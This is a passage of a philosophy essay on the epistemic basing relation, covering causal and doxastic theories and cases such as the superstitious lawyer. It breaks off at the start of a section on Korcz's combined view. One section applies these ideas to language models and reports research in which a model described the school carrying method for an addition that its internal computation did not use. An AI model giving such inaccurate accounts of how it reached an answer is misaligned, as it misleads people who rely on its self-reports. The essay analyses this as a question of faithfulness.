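# The Basing Relation: Believing and Acting for Reasons, in People and in Language Models

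## Having a reason and believing or acting for it

The basing relation is the relation between a belief or action and the reason for which a person believes or acts. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, often introduce it by comparing two people with the same evidence. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ru Ye describes two students in the same course, Anna and Barry. Both have done exceptionally well in their papers and exams, which gives them strong evidence that they will get an A, and both believe they will. Anna bases her belief on that evidence, but Barry believes he will get an A because he hopes it is true.

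Anna's belief seems better than Barry's, though her evidence is no stronger, because her belief is connected to the evidence and his is not. To mark this difference, epistemologists distinguish two kinds of justification. A person has propositional justification for a belief when she has good enough reasons for it, whether or not she believes it for those reasons. She has doxastic justification (from the Greek for "belief") when she believes it on the basis of good enough reasons. Anna and Barry both have propositional justification, but only Anna has doxastic justification. Patrick Bondy writes in *Epistemic basing relation* (2017) that people sometimes have good reasons for a belief but don't base it on them, and that the belief then seems less than fully justified.

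The difference is easy to miss while the evidence is good. If the exams had gone badly, Anna would presumably have changed her mind, but Barry might well have kept his belief if he went on hoping.

Some philosophers start from doxastic justification and define propositional justification in terms of it. On this view, Barry's exam results justify the proposition that he will get an A because, if he believed it on the basis of those results, his belief would be justified. Ye points out that this approach still needs an account of basing, which is now part of the definition of both kinds of justification. An account of inference needs one too, because a person who infers that the street is wet from the fact that it is raining comes to believe the first thing on the basis of the second. If she does not, she has had both thoughts without inferring one from the other. A basis need not be a premise,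 however. On many views, someone who sees a table and believes that there is a table bases the belief on the visual experience, without any inference. Philosophers disagree about what the basing relation consists in, including whether it is a kind of causation and whether it requires a judgement that the reason is good. Cases like Anna and Barry's are among those their theories have to fit.

### Three things people call a reason

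A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief or action, whether or not anyone responds to it. *Reasons for Action* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a finance minister deciding whether to tax sugary drinks. If the tax will reduce child obesity, that is a normative reason to introduce it, even if the minister does so only because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

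A motivating reason, or basis, is a reason for which someone believes or acts, and it can be a very poor one. In *Epistemic Reasons II*, Kurt Sylvan's guide to the literature, a man called Bobby thinks that he will be reunited with an old friend because he read it in a fortune cookie. (Sylvan prefers the term "operative reason", because it sounds odd to speak of motivation to believe something.) Suspending judgement can also have a basis. In another of Sylvan's examples, Edna withholds judgement on string theory because it makes too few falsifiable predictions.

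Sylvan contrasts both of them with Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion is a merely explanatory reason why she has them, meaning one that explains how a belief or action came about without being the thinker's own reason for it. A neurologist would cite the lesion to explain Jessie's beliefs, but Jessie would not cite it as her reason for them, and learning of it would give her grounds to distrust them.

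Barry's hope is harder to classify. It might be a bad basis, like the cookie, or it might be more like the lesion, causing the belief without Barry treating it as support. Ye doubts that anyone can base a belief on a wish while thinking that the wish has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Either way, Barry doesn't base his belief on the exam results, which is enough for the comparison with Anna.

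A person can have a motivating reason without a normative one, and vice versa. Derek Parfit imagines jumping into a canal because of a mistaken belief. The belief gives the jumper a motivating reason, but there is no normative reason to jump. If the canal is frozen and the jumper has not noticed, the ice is a normative reason not to jump, but it does not affect the decision.

A basis can be false as well as weak. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity, though she has been faithful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the play to distinguish what moves Othello, her supposed infidelity, from what explains his act, the fact that he believes in it. He deliberates only about what Desdemona has done, not about his own belief. Philosophers dispute whether a falsehood can strictly be anyone's reason. Peter Unger found it inconsistent to say that a man's reason was that the store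 was going to close, when it was not. Jonathan Dancy sees nothing wrong with saying that a man acted because it would increase his pension, and then adding that he was mistaken about the pension. They disagree about what reasons are mainly for. A falsehood can serve as a premise in reasoning but cannot justify or explain, so whether it can be a reason depends on which of these roles matters more. Counting falsehoods as reasons is more convenient for the study of basing, since people plainly do reason from false premises and a theory has to cover those cases.

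According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most epistemologists hold that a belief must have a basis to be justified, but that a basis alone is not enough. Ye, however, thinks that belief in a very basic rule of inference, such as the rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q", can be justified without resting on any further reason.

Bobby's case shows that a belief can have a basis without being justified. More surprisingly, a belief can be based on good reasons and still not be justified, so knowing a person's reason does not settle whether she reasoned well from it. Ye adapts a case from John Turri in which a detective has fingerprints and testimony that strongly support a suspect's guilt, and believes on that basis that the suspect is the murderer. But he takes the evidence to point to the suspect only because he has consulted tea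 leaves. In a second case, Susan sees that it is raining, knows that either it is not raining or the street is wet, and concludes that the street is wet. The inference is valid, but she draws it because she thinks that anything follows from those two premises. Both base a belief on something that supports it, yet neither belief seems justified. Turri concludes that the usual definition of doxastic justification is wrong. Ye keeps the definition but adds that the belief must be *properly* based on the good reasons.

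### What a language model computes and what it writes

People also ask language models for their reasons, but the request is less clear than it sounds. A language model is a program that handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is a neural network, made of many layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called its weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an algorithm adjusts the weights during training whenever the model makes mistakes, so the network learns to pick out patterns in its data without anyone writing its rules by hand.

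When someone then asks the model a question, the weights ordinarily stay as training left them. The activations, which are the values the units take on as the text passes through the layers, change from one question to the next. The model uses them to compute how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes.

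Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies Pythagoras's theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, adds 5, 12 and 13, and answers 30 cm. It produces the steps by the same mechanism as the answer. As *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) notes, models trained to reason at length in this way use the same token-by-token loop as other language models.

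Suppose the user now asks, "How did you get 30?" The model writes an after-the-fact explanation, which may or may not closely repeat the chain of thought. The tokens of the chain go back into the network as input before the answer appears, so they can affect the answer, though whether they do in a given case is a question for experiment. The after-the-fact explanation cannot have affected the answer, because the model wrote it later.

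Any of three texts may be taken for the model's "reasons". The chain of thought has the best claim by name, since developers call it reasoning. But the answer often includes a justification too ("30 cm, because the third side is 13 cm"), and a user who asks for the model's reasons afterward gets another explanation. The three can differ, so when someone reports that a model gave a certain reason for its answer, it helps to know which text they mean.

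None of the three is a record of the activations, but this doesn't show that the activations are the model's real reasons. They produce the answer, but Jessie's lesion also produces her beliefs without being one of her reasons. It takes further argument to establish whether anything inside a model counts as its own reason.

### Coherent, grounded, and true to the basis

An explanation can be good or bad in several ways. It is coherent if its steps follow from one another and nothing in it contradicts anything else, which a reader can check from the text alone. It is grounded if it fits the facts it is about, which the reader has to check against the world. It reports a basis if it names what the answer it explains is in fact based on. Checking this requires knowing how the answer came about, which a reader can't determine from the text or the subject matter.

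Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, draws a similar three-way distinction and has used it to test a model on engineering tasks. His third condition is somewhat more demanding, because it requires the system's action to result from its explanation, so that it does the right thing because of a correct understanding. An explanation that a model writes after answering cannot meet that condition as stated, but it could still be an accurate report of what the answer was based on.

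The three can differ even when a model adds two numbers. Anthropic's researchers traced the activations in one of the company's smaller models of the time, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59 without writing any steps. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that computed its last digit exactly, which combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, write the 5, carry the 1.

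That explanation is coherent. It is also grounded as an account of why 36 and 59 make 95, because the school method is correct and yields 95. But it fails as an account of what the model's answer rested on. Someone who asks "how did you get that?" could want either account.

How badly the model's explanation fails is debatable. Anthropic concedes that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what the researchers see may be an artefact of their tools. Barez and colleagues, who retell the case, treat the failure as an omission, because the explanation leaves out the shortcuts that the model used. They also class it as a failure of the chain of thought, although the model wrote the explanation afterwards, on request, so even specialists sometimes confuse the two kinds of text.

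*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* argues that people who ask a model "why did you say that?" usually want it to justify the content of its answer, not describe its activations, and that a model has explained itself once it gives that justification. This is fair for a user who only wants to know whether 95 is right. The justification is much less useful to someone who wants to know how the model will behave on the next problem, because that depends on the method the model used, which may not be the school method.

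Barry's case raises the same difficulty more simply. If asked why he expects an A, he may well point to his exam results. His explanation would be coherent, every fact in it would be true, and Anna would give the same one. Only Anna, though, would be reporting the basis of her belief, and nobody could tell this from the words alone. Othello is the reverse case. When he says that he killed Desdemona for her infidelity, he reports his basis accurately, but she was not unfaithful.

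Researchers who work on language models more often discuss faithfulness, the degree to which a stated explanation reports what actually produced the answer. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. Giving a faithful explanation is close to reporting a basis, but faithfulness concerns causes, and a cause need not be a reason. If a faulty chip flipped a model's answer from yes to no, a faithful explanation would have to mention the chip, but nobody would call the chip the model's reason for saying no.

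## The view that basing is causation

According to the simplest theory of the basing relation, a belief is based on a reason when the reason causes it. This explains the difference between Anna and Barry, because her exam results cause her to believe that she will get an A, and his do not. In most versions of the theory the reason is a mental state, so strictly speaking, what Anna thinks about her exams causes her belief.

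Someone who holds that basing is causation need not accept a causal theory of justification, on which having the right kind of cause is enough to make a belief justified. They can hold that logic, or fit with a person's other beliefs, determines whether a reason is good, and appeal to causes only to explain whether the person has used it.

Many epistemologists treat the causal theory as the default, and Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, complains that they rarely argue for it. He argues first that reasons make a difference. Suppose we assume that a juror believes the defendant guilty because of an eyewitness's testimony, then learn that the testimony made no difference to whether, or how strongly, she believes it. We would conclude that the testimony was not her reason. Turri also argues that something must explain why one reason is a person's basis and another is not. His example is Butch,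 a master butcher who can judge the weight of meat by eye as reliably as a scale can. Butch reads "25 pounds" on the scale under a slab, and can also just see that the slab weighs about 25 pounds. If he believes it for only one of these reasons, that fact can hardly lack an explanation. Causation would explain both points, since causes make a difference to their effects, and Butch's reason would be whichever one caused his belief. Turri concludes that basing requires causation because no rival theory explains as much. He admits that this step is incomplete, because a theory nobody has thought of yet might do as well.

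The reason need only be one cause among others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a person who has two sufficient reasons for a belief to a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle. Either the four corner legs or the middle leg alone could hold the table up. Likewise, either reason alone would sustain the belief, and the belief is based on both. This is a problem for a rival view that Bondy describes, the dispositional account. On that account, roughly, a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise the belief or give it up on losing the reason. But a person with two sufficient reasons might lose either one and go on believing exactly as before.

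### Producing a belief and sustaining it

Paul Moser gave one of the better-known causal definitions in 1989, limited to reasons that justify. On his account, a person's belief that P is based on such a reason, Q, when believing Q and associating P with Q together causally sustain the belief "in a nondeviant manner". To sustain a belief is to keep it in place. To associate P with Q is to have been directly aware, at some time, that Q supports P, and as a result to be disposed to think of Q when attending to one's evidence for P. The awareness need not be in words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to being aware of one's thirst before thinking "I'm thirsty".

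Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, objects that people often base beliefs on evidence without ever noticing that it supports them. Someone reads in an astronomy textbook that the sun has spots and believes it. He realises only later that his belief rested all along on other beliefs, such as that the textbook is reliable. Korcz also imagines a bar whose subliminal messages lead patrons to believe, correctly, that it sells hot pretzels. He thinks that patrons who respond reliably to such messages may know this on the basis of messages they never noticed. The textbook is the better example, because a message that nobody notices may seem closer to Jessie's brain lesion than to a reason. A causal theorist can drop the association condition, but then causation alone must account for basing.

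Moser uses the word "sustained", but a reason might instead be a basis because it *produced* the belief, whether or not it still supports the belief. Most people cannot remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, yet they seem justified in believing it. Alvin Goldman used cases of forgotten evidence like this to argue that a belief can be justified by reasons its holder no longer has. If that is right, and justification requires a basis, it is natural to say that the belief about tigers is still based on whatever first produced it, perhaps a page in a children's book.

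The other side starts from the intuition that nobody can be justified in a belief for which she now has no reason. On this view, something else has replaced the old evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a person might rely on the thought that she feels sure about the tigers and that such feelings have proved reliable in the past. But few people have ever reasoned this way about tigers. For a causal theorist, the feeling of sureness or the record of past success must actually sustain the belief, so having this reasoning available isn't enough.

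It helps to ask what a belief is based on at a particular time, because its basis can change while its content stays the same. Barry might first believe that he will get an A because he hopes so, and later, when the hope has faded, go on believing it because of his results. A theory that covers only how beliefs begin could not allow for this change.

The idea of sustaining also allows for beliefs that support each other. In *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, McCain (2011) describes Sally, who is doing a crossword. She believes that one across is "acidic" partly because she believes that one down is "airplane", and vice versa. If causation can run in only one direction, it is hard to see how each belief could be partly based on the other. McCain compares the beliefs to two playing cards that lean together and keep each other upright. He argues that whatever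 the right account of the cards is, a causal theorist can give the same account of Sally's beliefs.

### Sylvia and the spilled tea

Moser's definition requires the sustaining to be "nondeviant", a word philosophers have found very hard to explain. Alvin Plantinga's example shows why it is needed. He suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her, which rattles him so much that he drops his tea and scalds his leg. He then believes that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helps cause his belief about his leg, but it is plainly not his reason for it. A causal chain is deviant when, as here, a reason causes a belief without becoming its basis.

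A causal chain from a reason to a belief can go wrong in other ways besides spilled tea. In an example from John Pollock and Joseph Cruz, Joe believes that he is late for class, hurries, slips, lands on his back, and sees birds in a tree. His belief that he is late causes him to believe that there are birds in the tree, but it isn't his reason for believing it. Strong emotions, wandering thoughts and faults in the brain can create the same kind of chain. No list of bad chains would be complete, so the causal theorist needs to say what the good ones have in common.

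A causal theorist could require the reason to be the immediate cause of the belief, with nothing in between. That handles the cases of Joe and Sylvia, but Turri points out that it may exclude far too much. Electrical and chemical events in the nervous system may always come between an experience and the resulting belief, yet people do believe things on the basis of what they see. The causal theorist could instead require that no other *mental* state come between the reason and the belief. McCain develops this idea in his definition.

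### McCain's definition

McCain borrows his account of causation from James Woodward. An intervention is a change that an ideal experimenter makes to one factor without affecting the outcome in any other way. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability.

Two kinds of cause matter for the definition, and McCain explains them with an example. An agent plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen, but it fails. By chance, faulty wiring in the room short-circuits, and the resulting spark starts a fire. A *direct cause* is a factor that could make a difference to the outcome while we hold everything else fixed at some setting. The spark is a direct cause of the fire, but the short circuit is not, because it can start a fire only by making a spark. If we hold fixed whether there is a spark, changing the wiring doesn't affect whether there is a fire. Oddly,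 the failed device also counts as a direct cause, because in a room with oxygen and no spark, there would be a fire if the device worked and none if it didn't.

An *actual cause* is a factor whose actual state made a difference to what happened. The short circuit, the spark and the oxygen were actual causes of the fire, but the device was not. Only the spark and the oxygen were causes of both kinds.

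According to McCain, a person's belief is based on her reasons at a given time if and only if three conditions hold at that time:

1. Each of the reasons is a direct cause of her having the belief.
2. Each of the reasons is an actual cause of her having the belief.
3. If an intervention removed all the other direct causes and left her reasons as they are, she would still have the belief.

Suppose Barry pays no attention to his exam results, so without his hope he would have no opinion about his grade. Then changing what he knows about the results would not change his belief, so the results are not an actual cause of it and the second condition fails. The third condition also fails, because removing the hope would remove the belief.

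The third condition covers people who are partly like Anna and partly like Barry. In another of McCain's cases, Sally has a good reason to believe something and also badly wants it to be true, and either the reason or the wish would have been enough by itself. Without the reason she would still have the belief, because of the wish, so a test that asked only about removing the reason would not count it as a cause. Woodward's test for an actual cause does count it, because the experimenter can first switch off the wish, which by itself leaves her belief unchanged, and then see that removing the reason removes the belief. The third condition also holds, because the reason can support the belief alone. Her belief is therefore based on her reason, despite the wish. McCain thinks this is the right result, since dubious influences probably help to sustain a great many ordinary beliefs. If Sally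 had needed the reason and the wish together, the third condition would have failed.

If the scald is held fixed, Plantinga will believe that his leg hurts whether or not he believes that he sees Sylvia. Under the definition, his belief about Sylvia is therefore not a direct cause, any more than the short circuit was, and his belief about his leg is based on the pain. McCain also gives a case in which the whole causal chain is mental. Sally's reasons for a belief happen to make her think about how much she likes butterflies, and that thought makes her believe it. Here too the reasons act only through something else, so the belief is not based on them.

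A drawback of this solution is that a belief can never be based on a reason that affects it only through another belief. Suppose Sally believes p and "if p then q", and infers q. She also believes "if q then t", and so infers t. Her belief in p affects her belief in t only through her belief in q. On McCain's definition, then, her belief in t is based on q and "if q then t", but not on p, even though her belief in q is based on p. The basing relation is therefore not transitive. Yet if somebody asked Sally why she believes t, she might well start with p.

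McCain replies that Sally's justification for believing t still *depends* on p. She is justified in believing t only if she is justified in believing q, which requires basing her belief in q on good reasons, including p. This seems reasonable, and the drawback may be partly a matter of wording. Anyone who wants a wider relation can define it as a chain in which every link is a case of basing. Sally's belief in t would then rest on her belief in p, but Plantinga's belief about his leg would still not rest on seeing Sylvia, because his pain is not based on seeing her.

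Flowerree, in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, sees a regress in McCain's reply. If well-based beliefs must rest on evidence that is itself well based, the chain seems to have no beginning. But McCain requires only the beliefs in the chain to be well based. When Sally believes that there is a red patch because she sees one, the chain can begin with her visual experience, which is not a belief and needs no basis.

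### The superstitious lawyer

Deviant chains suggest that causation is not enough for basing. In 1971 Keith Lehrer argued that it is not necessary either. In his example, someone has committed eight murders. All the evidence indicates that a lawyer's client committed the first seven, and everyone assumes that he also committed the eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and a reading convinces him that his client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated but valid line of reasoning which shows that his client is innocent of that murder, and he recognises that it shows this. But the murders are so horrible that he, like everyone else, longs to believe that the killer of all eight victims has been caught. Only his faith in the cards overcomes that longing. Without it he would think his client guilty, even if he knew the argument.

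Lehrer holds that the lawyer knows that his client is innocent. If so, the lawyer's belief is justified and must be based on a good reason. His only good reason is the argument, which neither causes nor sustains his belief. So if Lehrer is right, basing does not require causation.

Most causal theorists reject the first step. Goldman wrote that if he clearly imagines the lawyer believing solely because of the cards, "it seems intuitively wrong to say that he knows". Korcz sets out Robert Audi's reasons for the same verdict. The lawyer would have believed a falsehood if the cards had indicated guilt. He would have thought his client innocent even if the man had been guilty, so long as the cards indicated innocence, and he would have accused the man's wife if they had implicated her. Korcz answers that these objections all depend on the cards being unreliable. If the lawyer knew that they were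 perfectly reliable, the argument could still add to his justification. But in that case he would already have a good reason that causes his belief, and a causal theorist could attribute all of his justification to that reason.

Turri agrees with Goldman, but concedes that he has found no plausible way to argue the point without begging the question. The concession is important because people's views of basing affect how they see the case. Someone who already thinks that a reason must move a person will say that the lawyer has a good argument but believes out of superstition, while someone who thinks that appreciating a reason is enough will say that he has worked out that his client is innocent. Some philosophers doubt that such a lawyer could exist. If he accepts every premise and is still entirely unmoved, perhaps he hasn't seen that together they prove his client innocent.

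Bondy and Carter's *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference* may be the best recent defence of Lehrer's side. Bondy and Carter do not claim that Lehrer's lawyer has knowledge, since he could easily have drawn a different card and so may well lack it. They replace the murders and the tarot with a simpler story, in which a lawyer works for a cabal of brain scientists. By careful reasoning she recognises that her evidence shows her client to be innocent, and she believes that he is, but the scientists have made the evidence causally inert in her mind. She would let it influence her belief if she could. Bondy and Carter think that she has plainly *inferred* that her client is innocent, and that inferring something from premises one believes is enough to base one's belief on them. They challenge the causal theorist to explain why it should matter that the evidence is inert when the inference is otherwise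 normal.

The causal theorist can question whether the lawyer has made an inference. If to infer is to form a belief, or continue to hold it, *because of* one's premises, then the scientists have left the lawyer unable to infer anything about her client. She has only noticed that the evidence supports her belief. The dispute is therefore about whether judging that one's evidence supports a belief one holds can be an inference when the evidence neither produces nor sustains the belief.

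### Swain's repair

Marshall Swain wanted to allow that the lawyer's belief is based on the argument and still analyse basing in terms of causes, so he extended the analysis to reasons that *would* have caused the belief. He calls a reason that does not cause a belief a *pseudo-overdeterminant* of it if the reason would have caused the belief had none of the belief's actual causes occurred and had the person still had both the reason and the belief. The condition must suppose that the person still has the belief because, without the cards, the lawyer would have thought his client guilty.

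To apply this to the lawyer, imagine that he never consulted the cards, that he has the argument, and that he believes his client innocent anyway. His longing to see one man guilty of all eight murders cannot be at work in this imagined situation, because with no cards to oppose it, it would have kept him from believing in his client's innocence. Nothing else stands in the argument's way. So in this situation the argument would cause his belief, and on Swain's theory that is enough to make it a basis of the belief he actually has. (Turri nevertheless quotes Swain as seeing no ground for crediting the lawyer with knowledge.)

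A reason that merely would have caused a belief has made no difference to it, and making a difference is what seemed distinctive of reasons. Turri illustrates the point with baseball. Curt Schilling pitches for the Red Sox in the deciding game and they win 2–0, while Pedro Martinez sits in the clubhouse. Had Schilling not pitched, Martinez would have pitched and won. Martinez is therefore a pseudo-overdeterminant of the victory, even though he had no part in it.

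Joseph Tolliver found a more specific problem with Swain's theory. A physics student knows that a pendulum's length can be calculated from its period, the time it takes to complete a swing, and vice versa. She measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period, so her belief about the period is clearly based on her belief about the length, and not the other way round. But according to Tolliver, if she had held both beliefs without ever measuring the pendulum, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore implies that her belief about the length is based on her belief about the period.

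A defender of Swain can reply that the imagined situation changes too much. Swain allows only the smallest necessary changes to what the person believes and has reason to believe. For the period to support the length, the student would have to infer the length from the period, which she has never done. If the test forbids new inferences, it no longer gives the wrong result. The restriction doesn't change the result in the lawyer's case, because he has already gone through his argument and seen what follows from it.

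This reply works for a student who has never thought about the reverse calculation. But suppose that, after finding the period, she runs the calculation backwards in her head and gets the length she measured. She now needs no new inference, so by Swain's test her belief about the length is partly based on the period. Yet she still seems to believe that the pendulum is that long only because she measured it. She learned nothing new about the length from the check, because she had calculated the period from the measured length.

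Korcz adds a lawyer who *rejects* the argument. The way her cards fall convinces her that only her client's good character shows he is innocent, so she dismisses the evidence that he could not have got hold of the weapon. Without the cards, she would not doubt that evidence, and the argument would cause her to believe he is innocent. By Swain's test, she therefore bases her belief on an argument she thinks is bad. Swain could revise the test to hold her doubts fixed, but Korcz suspects that someone could adapt the example to defeat each new version.

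### The right kind of causing

If Goldman is right about the lawyer, the causal view does not need Swain's repair. Its defenders still have to explain which causes are bases. McCain answers that bases are direct causes, but this is less settled than the case of Sylvia makes it seem.

Flowerree argues that evidence is never a direct cause of belief. A person's evidence supports endlessly many conclusions, most of which she never considers, so evidence alone cannot produce a belief, and something must first raise the question. The evidence then makes it *seem* to her that the answer is p, and she is disposed to believe what seems to be so. If we hold that seeming and that disposition fixed, changing the evidence makes no difference to what she believes. The evidence is then in the same position as the short circuit, so by McCain's definition no belief is ever based on evidence.

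Whether one factor is a direct cause of another depends on which factors the experimenter has listed, so McCain could answer by leaving the seeming off the list. He says that the list should consist mainly of mental states that can justify or defeat a belief. But a seeming may well be such a state, and if it is listed, Anna's belief is based on how things seem to her and not on her exam results. If the seeming can be left off, it is unclear why Plantinga's pain must be included. Without the pain and the spilled tea on the list, seeing Sylvia counts as a direct cause of his belief about his leg.

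Michael Strevens has raised a similar worry, that Woodward's theory makes causation relative to a perspective. Woodward replies that anything that counts as a cause relative to one list of factors is a cause outright, because adding factors to the list never takes that status away. McCain (2015), in *Interventionism Defended*, supports this reply. It may hold for causes in general, which can act through intermediaries, but it fails for direct causes, because adding an intermediate link stops a cause from being direct.

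Other cases involve no intermediate mental state. Turri describes Wilt, who believes that his lettuce has wilted. A random fault in his brain makes this belief the immediate mental cause of another, that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. His belief about the lettuce is clearly not his reason for the second belief. McCain's three conditions exclude this case, but only because he restricts them to mental states that actually support the belief, and that restriction also excludes every bad reason. His definition of bases in general, good or bad, keeps only the first two conditions. By that definition, Wilt's belief about the lettuce is as much a basis as Bobby's fortune cookie. Jessie's lesion apparently is too, since McCain includes brain damage and other outside influences in his list of factors.

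McCain also considers a person whose good reasons cause the belief they support, but by a deviant path through the brain. He holds that her belief is still based on those reasons, because it does not matter how the underlying neurons behave as long as the right mental states are connected. Anyone who is sure that Wilt has no reason for his forecast may hesitate to agree. If the same random fault had instead linked a belief about the Patriots' new quarterback to the forecast, the cause would have been a good reason, but Wilt would have been no more responsive to it than he was to the lettuce.

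A causal theory therefore has to explain how a reason moves a person *as* a reason, and requiring the causation to be direct does not seem to capture that. Ye proposes that the person must believe the reason supports the conclusion, and that this belief must help bring it about that the reason causes the person to draw the conclusion. Korcz also gives such judgements a role, though in his theory they can sometimes replace the causal link. Turri instead requires the causation to express the thinker's own habits of reasoning, which excludes causation through a random fault in the brain.

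## The view that basing needs a judgement that the reason is good

Causal theorists find it hard to explain how a reason moves a person *as* a reason, and not just as spilled tea or a fault in the brain might. A doxastic theory of basing says instead that a belief is based on a reason when the person judges that the reason supports it. This judgement is itself a belief. In the purest version of the theory, the judgement is enough for basing, whatever caused the original belief. Helen Longino and Robert Audi hold that it is necessary but not enough, because the reason must also cause the belief.

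Supporters of the theory think that weighing a reason should bear on whether one believes for that reason. Suppose a juror spends an afternoon considering an eyewitness's testimony and decides that it is good evidence of guilt. On a purely causal theory, her assessment helps make the testimony her reason only if it changes what causes her belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it would be odd if conscious evaluation were, in principle, completely irrelevant in this way.

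In *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, Leite imagines a man who says that his lawn has moles and gives as his reasons that it is full of holes, hillocks and collapsed tunnels. Asked whether these are good reasons for thinking that a lawn has moles, the man replies that he has no views on that. Leite can't fully imagine a competent adult saying this seriously, and he asks how these considerations can be the man's reasons if the man doesn't even regard them as reasons. The example makes it plausible that anyone who *offers* a reason is committed to its being a good one. It is weaker evidence about believing for a reason, since people believe many things for reasons they never offer to anyone.

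### Tolliver's three conditions

Joseph Tolliver, whose pendulum case made trouble for Swain, agreed with Swain and Lehrer that the superstitious lawyer's belief is based on his argument. He proposed that a person bases a belief on a reason at a given time if and only if:

1. She holds the belief and accepts the reason.
2. She believes that the truth of the reason is evidence for the truth of the belief.
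3. If she were only now coming to accept the reason, she would become more confident that the belief is at least as likely to be true as she currently thinks it is.

The third condition gives basing a direction. When the physics student calculates the pendulum's period from its length, the result makes her no more confident about the length, because she needed the length to get it. So her belief about the length is not based on the period, even if she also calculates the length back from the period.

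This works only if we imagine her learning the period in the same way. If she had timed the swing with a stopwatch, the period would have confirmed her measurement of the length. Tolliver therefore has to hold fixed how she learned the period, which brings the origins of her beliefs back into a theory that was supposed to be only about her judgements. The lawyer also may not meet the third condition. If his faith in the cards is absolute, he may already be certain that his client is innocent, and then no argument could make him more confident.

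### Leite and the making of reasons

Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, attacks what he calls the Spectatorial Conception, an assumption he finds in most work on the subject. The assumption is that a person's reasons are already in place before she thinks about them, so when she states them she only reports what she has found. His main example is Gilbert Harman, who held that our reasons are the considerations that in fact led us to our beliefs, largely through unconscious reasoning.

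Leite points out that when people are asked "On what do you base that?", they usually think about the subject matter and settle on what they are prepared to rely on, rather than investigating their own psychology. If someone replied that she was fairly sure her reasons were such and such, we would often tell her to make up her mind. Leite compares stating one's reasons to declaring an intention. A person who sincerely says that she intends to resign ordinarily thereby intends to, unless something has gone badly wrong with her.

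Leite also argues from responsibility. If Harman were right, a person whose stated reasons had just collapsed under criticism could always console herself that those might not have been her real reasons. Yet we expect her either to give up the belief or to find better reasons. Leite thinks that basing a belief on a reason means taking on this kind of commitment. She must also be able to show the commitment in what she thinks and says, unless something such as repression or forgetfulness prevents her.

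Ye describes Leite as holding that a judgement about one's reasons is sufficient for basing. This doesn't fit one of Leite's examples. Leite believes that his driver's licence shows an address in the United States, and he takes this to support his belief that he lives there, but he doesn't base that belief on the licence, so the commitment has to be more than the judgement.

Suppose Barry believes out of hope that he will get an A, but sincerely offers his exam results as his reason. If basing is commitment, offering them may have made them his reason. Suppose Barry then learns that the results belong to another student but still expects an A. Leite can say that Barry never had the commitment, or that he had it and irrationality interfered. Either answer depends on what Barry's belief responds to, which is what causal theorists wanted to know. Leite seems right that people can *acquire* reasons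 by deliberating, and a causal theorist can accept this by adding that deliberation normally changes what sustains a belief.

### Children, hidden reasons and Ezekiel

Young children seem to believe things for reasons, though they lack the concept of evidence that Tolliver's second condition requires. A defender of the doxastic view can require less than a full judgement, such as the wordless awareness of support that Moser had in mind. Ye adds that a child doesn't need the term "evidential support", because a thought of the form "if this, then that" is close enough, even if it is unconscious.

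Some children can't do even this. Ye considers a two-year-old whose experience of a tree simply causes him to believe that there is a tree. Ye doubts that this belief is properly based on the experience, since nothing seems to distinguish this causation from a deviant causal chain. Leite accepts that dogs and toddlers lack the kind of justification that adults can have, because they lack the abilities that make adults responsible for their beliefs. This is reasonable as a claim about responsibility, but it doesn't establish that toddlers have no reasons.

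The second objection concerns reasons that a person is unaware of, since nobody can judge that a reason is good without knowing that she has it. One reply is that these are not reasons. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, discusses how people read each other's emotions from tiny facial movements that they couldn't list. He thinks that misreading a face is more like a visual illusion than like bad reasoning. This reply is less convincing for ordinary beliefs that a person no longer has in mind, such as a reader's belief that an astronomy textbook is reliable. For these cases, a defender of the view can say instead that the judgement that the reason is good is as much in the background as the reason itself.

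Ezekiel's case raises the opposite problem, because he has the judgement without the basing. He belongs to a religious cult and believes whatever its leader, Exidor, tells him. Exidor tells him that his faith in God is good evidence for every other belief he has, and Ezekiel accepts this too. It would be very strange if Ezekiel's belief that he had eggs for breakfast were now based on his belief in God. Tolliver's conditions don't obviously exclude this, since someone who trusted Exidor this much might well become more confident that he had eggs when he came to believe in God. Leite could answer that Ezekiel hasn't committed himself to giving up the belief about the eggs if he loses his faith. But the case seems to me decisive against the view that a judgement is sufficient for basing, unless that view limits where the judgement may come from.

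### A cause or a judgement

Korcz supplies such a limit in a theory that combines the two approaches. He holds that a belief can come to be based on a reason in either of two ways.

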